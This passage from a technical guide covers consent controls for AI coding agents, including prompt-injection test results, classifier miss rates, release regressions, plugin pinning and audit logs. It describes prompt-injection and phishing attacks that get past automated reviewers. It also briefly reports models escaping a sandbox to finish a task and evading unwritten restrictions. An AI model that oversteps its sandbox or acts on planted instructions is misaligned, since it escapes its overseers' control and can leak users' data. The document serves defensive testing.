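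Results from newer tests look better. Apollo Research, a safety company, shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more context. The classifier's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had not seen some of those attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the auto mode result is weak evidence about its classifier. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time under full access, so Auto-review and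 the sandbox together made a visible difference. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Whether a model's approval is consent

A user who chooses auto mode has authorised the classifier to decide, just as a manager can authorise an assistant to approve routine purchases. In Anthropic's study, the classifier made better decisions than the testers did. Its approvals can also be narrower than a person's, because any host access it grants a sandboxed command ends with that command.

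The objection to treating the reviewer's approval as delegated consent is that the reviewer judges only whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond the request. A fetch can be safe without anyone having agreed to it. Auto mode's classifier, for example, allows read-only web requests by default, so the agent can contact a site the user has never heard of. Auto mode is also now the starting mode for most interactive sessions, and a user who ignored the notice has hardly chosen to delegate.

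An automated reviewer's approval satisfies the promise "external fetches require consent" only if someone entitled to consent appointed the reviewer, and the reviewer checks that the user's wishes or the organisation's rules cover this destination and this data. If either condition is missing, the developer should make a weaker promise, for example that no external fetch runs without approval from a person, a standing rule or an automated reviewer.

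A product can also reserve some decisions for people. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, a rule to ask before a certain action still produces a prompt. Calls to MCP tools marked as needing user interaction also go directly to the user. Codex likewise sends the user app approvals for Computer Use, its feature for operating other programs.

### What error rates and clean runs support

With a miss rate of 17% per overeager action, the chance of at least one miss becomes much larger over a long session. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five overeager actions gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%.

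| Miss rate per action | 5 risky actions | 20 risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 61% | 98% |
| 7% | 30% | 77% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |

Real misses probably aren't independent. A reviewer that misreads a sentence as permission once may misread it the same way all five times. In the extreme case, where all five decisions succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 17%.

Independence also matters when no run fails. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is how 3,000 clean runs gave about 0.1%. 300 clean runs can therefore show only that the rate is below about 1%, and a single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. For the 720 attacks on each Claude model, the formula gives 0.4%. But if repeats of a scenario always have the same outcome, there are only 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%.

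Each bound covers only the configuration and model tested. Ji and colleagues' sessions each cost about 13 cents and took three minutes, so running 300 in sequence would cost $38 and take 15 hours. Repeating this for all 288 core configurations of the company in the previous section would cost nearly $11,000 and take 4,200 machine-hours. A cheaper approach is to use scripted models for most configurations and save live runs for those that change the reviewer, its instructions or what it receives.

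The bound doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, because it assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and an attacker studies the defence, discards what fails and repeats what works. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) says that weeks after the 0-of-720 result, a researcher reported a new attack that succeeded in three of five runs against one of the same models in auto mode. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but enough to show that the 0.4% bound didn't apply to this attack.

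The attack can also arrive in the user's own prompt, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where 24 of 25 runs completed the transfer. A reviewer looking for the user's intent then finds nothing wrong. Only limits outside the model, such as a sandbox's network rules, would have stopped the attack reliably. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that their own testers misled it into approving commands.

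### Generating live tests from a written requirement

People who write test cases for a live agent tend to write the ones they already have in mind. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes ASSERT, an open-source tool that generates test cases from the written requirement. It breaks the requirement into categories of behaviour, generates conversations for each and runs them against the real agent. It records a trace of model and tool calls, and a judge model then decides whether the agent broke the requirement.

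Microsoft tried ASSERT on a demonstration banking agent that had to verify authorisation before reading or changing sensitive customers' records. The agent's check was correct for deposit accounts, but developers had later added loans, brokerage and client records without connecting them to the check. ASSERT's test cases covered all four areas and exposed the gap. A consent check that covers the web-fetch tool but not a newer browser tool would have the same kind of defect.

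On 72 fixed prompts, the agent broke the rule in 8% of cases. A sterner system prompt reduced that to 6%, a difference of one or two cases, and a shared rule in code reduced it to zero. Zero failures in 72 cases is only enough evidence to put the failure rate below about 4%. The rule in code is stronger evidence because a developer can read it and test it in every area.

In Microsoft's other example, customers pressured the agent by claiming authority they hadn't proved. No data field separates such a request from a legitimate one, so Microsoft used a classifier. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a stricter prompt each eliminated the violations. But the agent mishandled permitted requests in 47% of cases with the stricter prompt, compared with 27% with the classifier or with neither. Measuring only violations would have hidden this difference. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026)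 recommends settling on a list of lawful requests before comparing guardrails, and requiring that the agent still honour every one of them under each guardrail, regardless of gains elsewhere.

The judge also needs testing. A judge that reads only the final answer can't tell whether authorisation came before the data, so ASSERT supplies the trace. Even with the right evidence, models can make systematic mistakes. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a model to decide which written security instructions a built-in permission rule could enforce, then checked its decisions against 180 human-labelled examples. The model repeatedly counted an instruction as enforceable if it mentioned a command, file or domain that a rule could block, even when no rule could express the whole condition.

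A judge of consent could easily make the equivalent mistake by finding an earlier approval in the trace and not checking that it covers this host. Auto mode's classifier made the same kind of error in most of the misses Anthropic examined. If the judge and the reviewer share a weakness, the judge will pass the runs in which that weakness made the reviewer fail.

Judge errors also loosen the bound. If the judge detects only 80% of violations, 300 runs that it passes show only that the violation rate is below 1.25%, instead of below 1%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of good runs will also produce about six false alarms in 300 runs. Ordinary code can check the host, expiry time and approver's identity without either problem, provided the trace records them. The judge is then needed only for questions of meaning, such as whether "read the release notes" covers a page on another site. People should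 label a sample of those decisions, including ones the judge passed, because the violations it missed won't be among the runs it flagged.

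## Keeping the property true through releases and plugin updates

Test results apply to one version of a product, with one model, one set of plugins and one state of the vendor's servers, and all of these change often. Anthropic's changelog lists at least 26 Claude Code releases on 21 days in October 2026. AR (2026), in *Claude Code Release Pulse*, counted 28 versions in August, with 735 listed changes. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that the latest version was 2.1.260 on 3 September and 2.1.335 by 3 December. Releasebot also lists nine releases of the Codex command-line version and six of the desktop app from 27 October to 18 November.

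A team can't repeat every test at this rate, so it has to work out which results each change has invalidated.

### Which evidence survives a change

| What changes | What should trigger a new check | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | Any new version | The written property, the stored failures, and tests of a gateway outside the product |
| Defaults | A different effective value on a fresh installation | Results from configurations that set the value explicitly |
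| Server-side switches | A different result from a fixed daily test on an unchanged version | Results with the switches off, for that configuration only |
| Model | A new model or snapshot, or a shift in a regular sample of live runs | Tests with a scripted model |
| Local plugin | A change in the installed files | Tests of the harness without the plugin |
| Remote tool | A changed tool list or description, and a fixed interval even without one | Tests of what the harness sends to the server |

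"Any new version" includes those that look trivial. Releasebot's entries for Codex 0.167.1 and 0.169.1 describe no changes, so a team that uses release notes to decide whether to test would have no basis for deciding.

Defaults can change and change back between two checks. On 29 September, Anthropic made unattended Claude Code runs start in auto mode if they had no mode set and either used another company's model service or had telemetry off. On 16 October, it returned them to the default mode, which asks for approval. A company that tested in mid-September and again in late October would have missed the 17 days in auto mode. Runs that set the mode explicitly kept it throughout, which is a good reason to set every value the promise depends on.

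Some changes take effect on a date rather than with a release. In early August, Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on three plans from 14 August. Vendors also use feature flags, which are switches that the product fetches from the vendor's servers. Since 6 November, users have been able to stop Claude Code from fetching flags, so that every flag takes its built-in value. This makes tests easier to repeat but creates a different configuration. The same release changed auto mode for most sessions without flags. If Anthropic's server can't check a call, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call instead of using its built-in classifier. Turning off telemetry in VS Code also turns off the flags, so a general editor preference can affect who approves a fetch call.

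Scripted-model tests stay valid when the model changes because they are designed to allow for anything a model may propose. Measurements of live runs and of automated reviewers don't stay valid, and the team may not notice that the model has changed. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* said in 2025 that the company would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex. Claude Code's administrators can now allow only exact model versions, so a new version stays blocked until someone lists it. Anthropic lets users choose the model for the auto-mode classifier that runs locally, but not for the one on its servers. A team that relies on the server classifier should therefore measure that classifier's error rate at regular intervals.

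### Controls that a better model outgrows

A new model can also weaken a control that nobody has changed. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, harnesses contain assumptions about what the model can't do, and these become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's harness periodically cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful.

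That stale assumption only wasted effort, but a stale assumption about security can do harm. In an early design of Anthropic's hosted agent service, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as access tokens. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach, which works however capable the model is. It rejected the more obvious fix of limiting what each token could do, because that assumes Claude can't do much with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

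Consent checks can contain similar assumptions, such as that the model won't guess the name of a hidden tool or write a command that the parser misreads. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and finds that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Whenever the model changes, the team should list the controls that work only because a model is unlikely to try something. They can then test those controls with a scripted model that tries each of those actions.

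### Three changes with unintended effects

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is a post-mortem of three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. They show how a behaviour change gets through testing, though none of them concerned permissions.

| Released | Intended change | Unintended effect | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower the default reasoning effort to reduce delays | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 34 days |
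| 26 March | Clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 15 days |
| 16 April | Tell the model to write less | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation | 4 days |

The idle-session bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change to the display, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Even after users complained, Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

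A consent bug like this would be even harder to find, because nobody would complain. The generated tests described earlier can trigger one by advancing their clock an hour. They should run on the exact build that users receive, with the same feature flags. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and now has more of its staff use the public build.

The verbosity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. It now runs a broad set for each model whenever it changes the prompt. Most users kept the lower default effort setting even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it. A default that weakens consent would therefore also stay in place for most users, even if the product announced it clearly.

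### A release procedure with a time budget

The times below are estimates for the company in the earlier example, which has 288 core configurations of Codex and ten optional plugins.

| Step | Time | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect new routes and settings | 30 minutes | One is missing from the inventory |
| 2. Compare old and new permissions | 20 minutes | A request that needed approval no longer does |
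| 3. Rerun stored failures | 15 minutes | Any failure |
| 4. Run generated tests | 1 hour, or a night for a large release | Any failure |
| 5. Try changed rules in log-only mode | 2 to 5 working days | The rule would refuse ordinary work |
| 6. Release to a few users | 6 working days | A fetch without a matching approval |
| 7. Monitor everyone | 15 minutes of a person's time a day | The same |

To detect new routes, the team runs the same script on the old and new versions, on a machine that records connections, and compares the tools, settings and hosts. This comparison would have revealed a change in the Claude Code release of 26 October. Since that release, sessions that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services load model settings from a file on an Anthropic server. Anthropic documented this request and provided a way to turn it off, but the request still needs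 a row in the inventory.

Permissions can loosen even if nobody edits a settings file. Before 20 October, Claude Code's list of allowed MCP servers also filtered certain servers that the administrator had installed. After that upgrade, those servers could load even if the list left them out. Since 9 November, tool calls made by mods (extensions that can answer permission questions) raise no prompt even if the user has an ask rule, though deny rules still apply. A team that enforces consent with an ask rule on web fetches should test whether a mod can now fetch without asking. Comparing settings files would reveal neither change, so the team should give the old and new versions the same few hundred requests and list every answer that differs. If the rules are written in Cedar, semantic comparison also covers requests outside that set.

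Stored failures are the shortened sequences from past defects, each with its configuration. Running 200 of them once in their original configuration, and once in the loosest permitted configuration on each of three operating systems, takes 800 runs, or about 13 minutes at one second each. Defects can come back, as the trust prompt and OpenCode's subagents showed. Other products' fixes are another source of cases. In October, for example, Anthropic fixed a regression in which cloud sessions could drop the user's answer to a permission prompt, and a defect in which hooks written as instructions allowed actions they should have blocked. The matching tests check that the fetch stays blocked when the answer is lost, and that a hook written as an instruction still blocks it.

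The first four steps take about two hours, including the hour calculated earlier for the generated tests, and a machine can do nearly all of the work.

### Trying a rule without enforcing it

A team can run a new rule in log-only mode on real requests to see how often it would have interrupted ordinary work. The existing rule must stay in force during the trial, because a log-only rule doesn't block anything. If the log-only switch applies to every rule at once, the team should run the trial on a test gateway.

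For a consent rule, the raw count of refusals overstates how many prompts users would see. Suppose the rule requires approval for each new host, and over two days it would have refused 400 fetches in 50 sessions. If each session contacted only two new hosts, four times each, one approval per host would have covered the later fetches, and users would have seen 100 prompts. The log also can't show whether the agent would have responded to a refusal by asking the user, giving up or trying another route. That can be observed only when the rule is enforced.

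A count of zero is also ambiguous, because the rule may never have run. AgentCore's traces include a field that shows whether temporal evaluation took place, but AWS notes that an evaluation doesn't mean a policy matched. The team should make a few requests that the rule should refuse and confirm that they appear in the log.

### Releasing to a few users first

Bolin (2025) explains in *Commit graph*, a copy of the project's change history, that Codex's developers can publish an alpha version, leave it in use for a while and then promote the same code to a full release. The wait has to be long enough for people to use the alpha, but Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI* lists two alphas from September 2026 that appeared only eight hours apart.

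A company can estimate how long it needs to wait. By the earlier rule of thumb, catching a problem that affects one session in 1,000 takes about 3,000 sessions. Fifty people who each start ten sessions a day reach that number in six working days. The early users should include every operating system and the less common plugins, and the logs have to record enough detail to reveal the problem. OpenAI uses managed settings on its own machines to test different configurations by team, user group or environment.

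Releases come out on most working days, too often to give each one a six-day trial. Anthropic says administrators can require an approved range of Claude Code versions, so a company could approve one version every two weeks and skip the rest. At October's rate, each approval would cover about a dozen releases. If a stored failure reappeared, a binary search would find the release responsible in at most four more runs.

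Waiting also delays security fixes. An urgent fix should go through the two-hour part of the procedure and then straight to everyone. Codex 0.170.0, for example, fixed permission updates and child threads that lost existing sandbox restrictions. A company shouldn't delay those fixes for two weeks to avoid unrelated changes.

### Knowing which plugin is installed

Plugins have their own release schedule. Claude Code and Codex update them automatically by default, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), so a plugin may change after a team has tested it. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) describes plugins with no pinned version, so reinstalling one fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment. It also points out that a plugin's skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, even though the user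 approved only the installation.

A team can identify a plugin in several ways:

| Identifier | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Name | What someone chose to call it |
| Version number | What the publisher claims to have released |
| Pinned commit | Which snapshot of the code the product should install |
| Hash of the installed files | Which files are on the machine |

A pin protects the user only if the product checks the installed files against it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI, Claude Code before version 2.1.179 and Codex before version 0.146.0 skipped this check. The fix is to abort the installation if the files don't match the pin.

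The team should record a hash of all the plugin's installed files, including hooks and server declarations, and check it each time the product loads the plugin. If the hash changes, the plugin's approvals should lapse until someone has reviewed the new version. A matching hash isn't enough, because an unchanged script can download a newer package each time it runs. The team also needs to pin the script's dependencies or use a network boundary to limit what it can reach.

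Similar or identical names can break the property even when the files don't change. Before 14 October, a Claude Code permission rule for an MCP server called `a` could also apply to a different server called `a__b`. Anthropic changed the matching so that a rule applies only to the server it names. Since November, Claude Code has also prevented users from adding another source under the same name as a marketplace (a catalogue of plugins) that an administrator has declared.

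### Remote tools

A company can read a local tool's code, pin it and check the files. None of this works for a remote MCP server, whose operator can change the code while the address, tool names and descriptions stay the same. Suppose a user approves a remote search tool in March, and in June its operator starts forwarding every query to a third company. The harness sends the same calls as before, so every local test still passes.

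A harness can save the server's list of tools, with their descriptions and input formats, and treat any difference as a new tool that needs approval. A remote tool's behavior can also change without any change to the list, so its approval should expire after a fixed period, and the harness should limit the data it sends. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises treating any others as untrusted. It suggests running them on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. Repeating that run at intervals makes sense because a tool can change after it is approved, although an operator could make it behave well whenever the data looks fake.

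### Changing the rules while a session is open

When someone adds or updates a temporal policy in AgentCore, the service ends the open sessions that use such policies. The next request in one of these sessions fails with a conflict error, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS says this is because a session's history is meaningful only against the policies in force when the session began. It mentions no exception for log-only rules, so even trying out a rule in log-only mode may interrupt people's work.

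The difficulty is general. Suppose a user approves docs.example at 10:00, when approvals cover only a host. At 10:30, the developer changes the rule so that an approval must also cover the data being sent. At 10:35, the agent tries to send part of a file to docs.example. The old approval doesn't mention data, so the new rule can't be applied to it without a further decision:

- If the harness reads the missing field as "any data", it allows something the user never considered.
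- If it reads the field as "no data", it refuses and has to ask again.
- If it keeps the old rule until the session ends, a long session stays exposed to whatever problem the update was meant to repair.

Asking again is the safest of these, and AgentCore's restart has the same effect on approvals. But a restart, like any new session, also erases the history needed to enforce prohibitions. An agent that had contacted nine hosts under a limit of ten can contact ten more after the restart. When a policy change ends the session, the harness should also end the conversation or carry lasting marks such as "has read secrets" into the new session.

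Claude Code can apply a changed permission rule from the next tool call because it checks each call against the rules separately. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.234 a command to edit the rules waited until the current turn had finished. If a user tried to withdraw a permission during a long turn, the agent could therefore have kept using it.

Hosted sessions have a similar problem when they move between machines. If a Claude Code cloud session can't keep all its deny and ask rules when it moves, it now drops the allow rules that applied only to that session, so the user may have to approve some actions again. Dropping permissions before prohibitions is a good principle for any transfer of state in which something has to be lost.

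Rule changes also complicate audits. Whether the agent obeyed at 10:05 depends on the rule in force at that time, so each recorded decision should include the policy version that produced it. Otherwise, an auditor could count a legitimate fetch as a violation, or excuse a real violation because the rule was later relaxed.

### Replaying production logs

Codex can export prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers and the network proxy's decisions. Besides investigating alerts with these records, OpenAI uses them to find out how often the sandbox blocks or prompts. A team can also convert them into the trace events defined earlier and run the consent property over them every day. A user's approval becomes a grant, and a connection that the proxy allowed becomes a fetch. Here is a simplified log from one session:

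| Time | Exported event | Event in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | User approves docs.example for the session | grant | |
| 10:05 | Proxy allows docs.example | fetch | Passes |
| 10:06 | Proxy denies files.example | None, because nothing left the machine | |
| 10:12 | Proxy allows packages.example | fetch | No matching grant |

The fetch at 10:12 may be a violation, or an administrator may have allowed that host for everyone. OpenAI's own settings, for example, allow all its subdomains without a prompt. The replay therefore needs the settings in force at the time, converted into standing grants, and an event for every revocation and mode change. OpenAI's list of examples includes neither kind of event, so a team should revoke an approval and see what the log records.

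Replaying the same logs against a proposed rule shows which past decisions the rule would have changed. This is quicker than a log-only trial and covers months of traffic. Like the trial, it can't show what the agent would have done differently after a refusal.

Several kinds of violation leave no trace in such logs:

- **Fetches outside the proxy:** A hook or a local MCP server can connect directly. Only an independent record of the machine's connections would show this.
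- **The wrong data to the right host:** Once a planted instruction has persuaded an agent to send out a file, Anthropic warns, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.
- **Remote activity:** The log ends at the call to the remote server.
- **Approvals the user didn't intend:** Before Claude Code 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while adding a comment to a file-edit prompt approved such edits for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, according to Anthropic. A log would record an ordinary approval.

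In Anthropic's hosted agent service, an append-only log is stored outside the harness, so it survives if the harness crashes. The harness still writes the entries, however, so any fetch it doesn't detect will be missing from the log.

The logging can also change with a release. On 21 October, Claude Code began to export an event for every tool call that a rule, a hook, the sandbox or another safety check had stopped or flagged, but Anthropic removed the event six days later. An alarm built on it would have stopped firing, just as it would if the product had no problems. To catch this, a scheduled job can attempt one forbidden fetch a day in each main configuration and raise an alarm if the refusal doesn't appear in the log.
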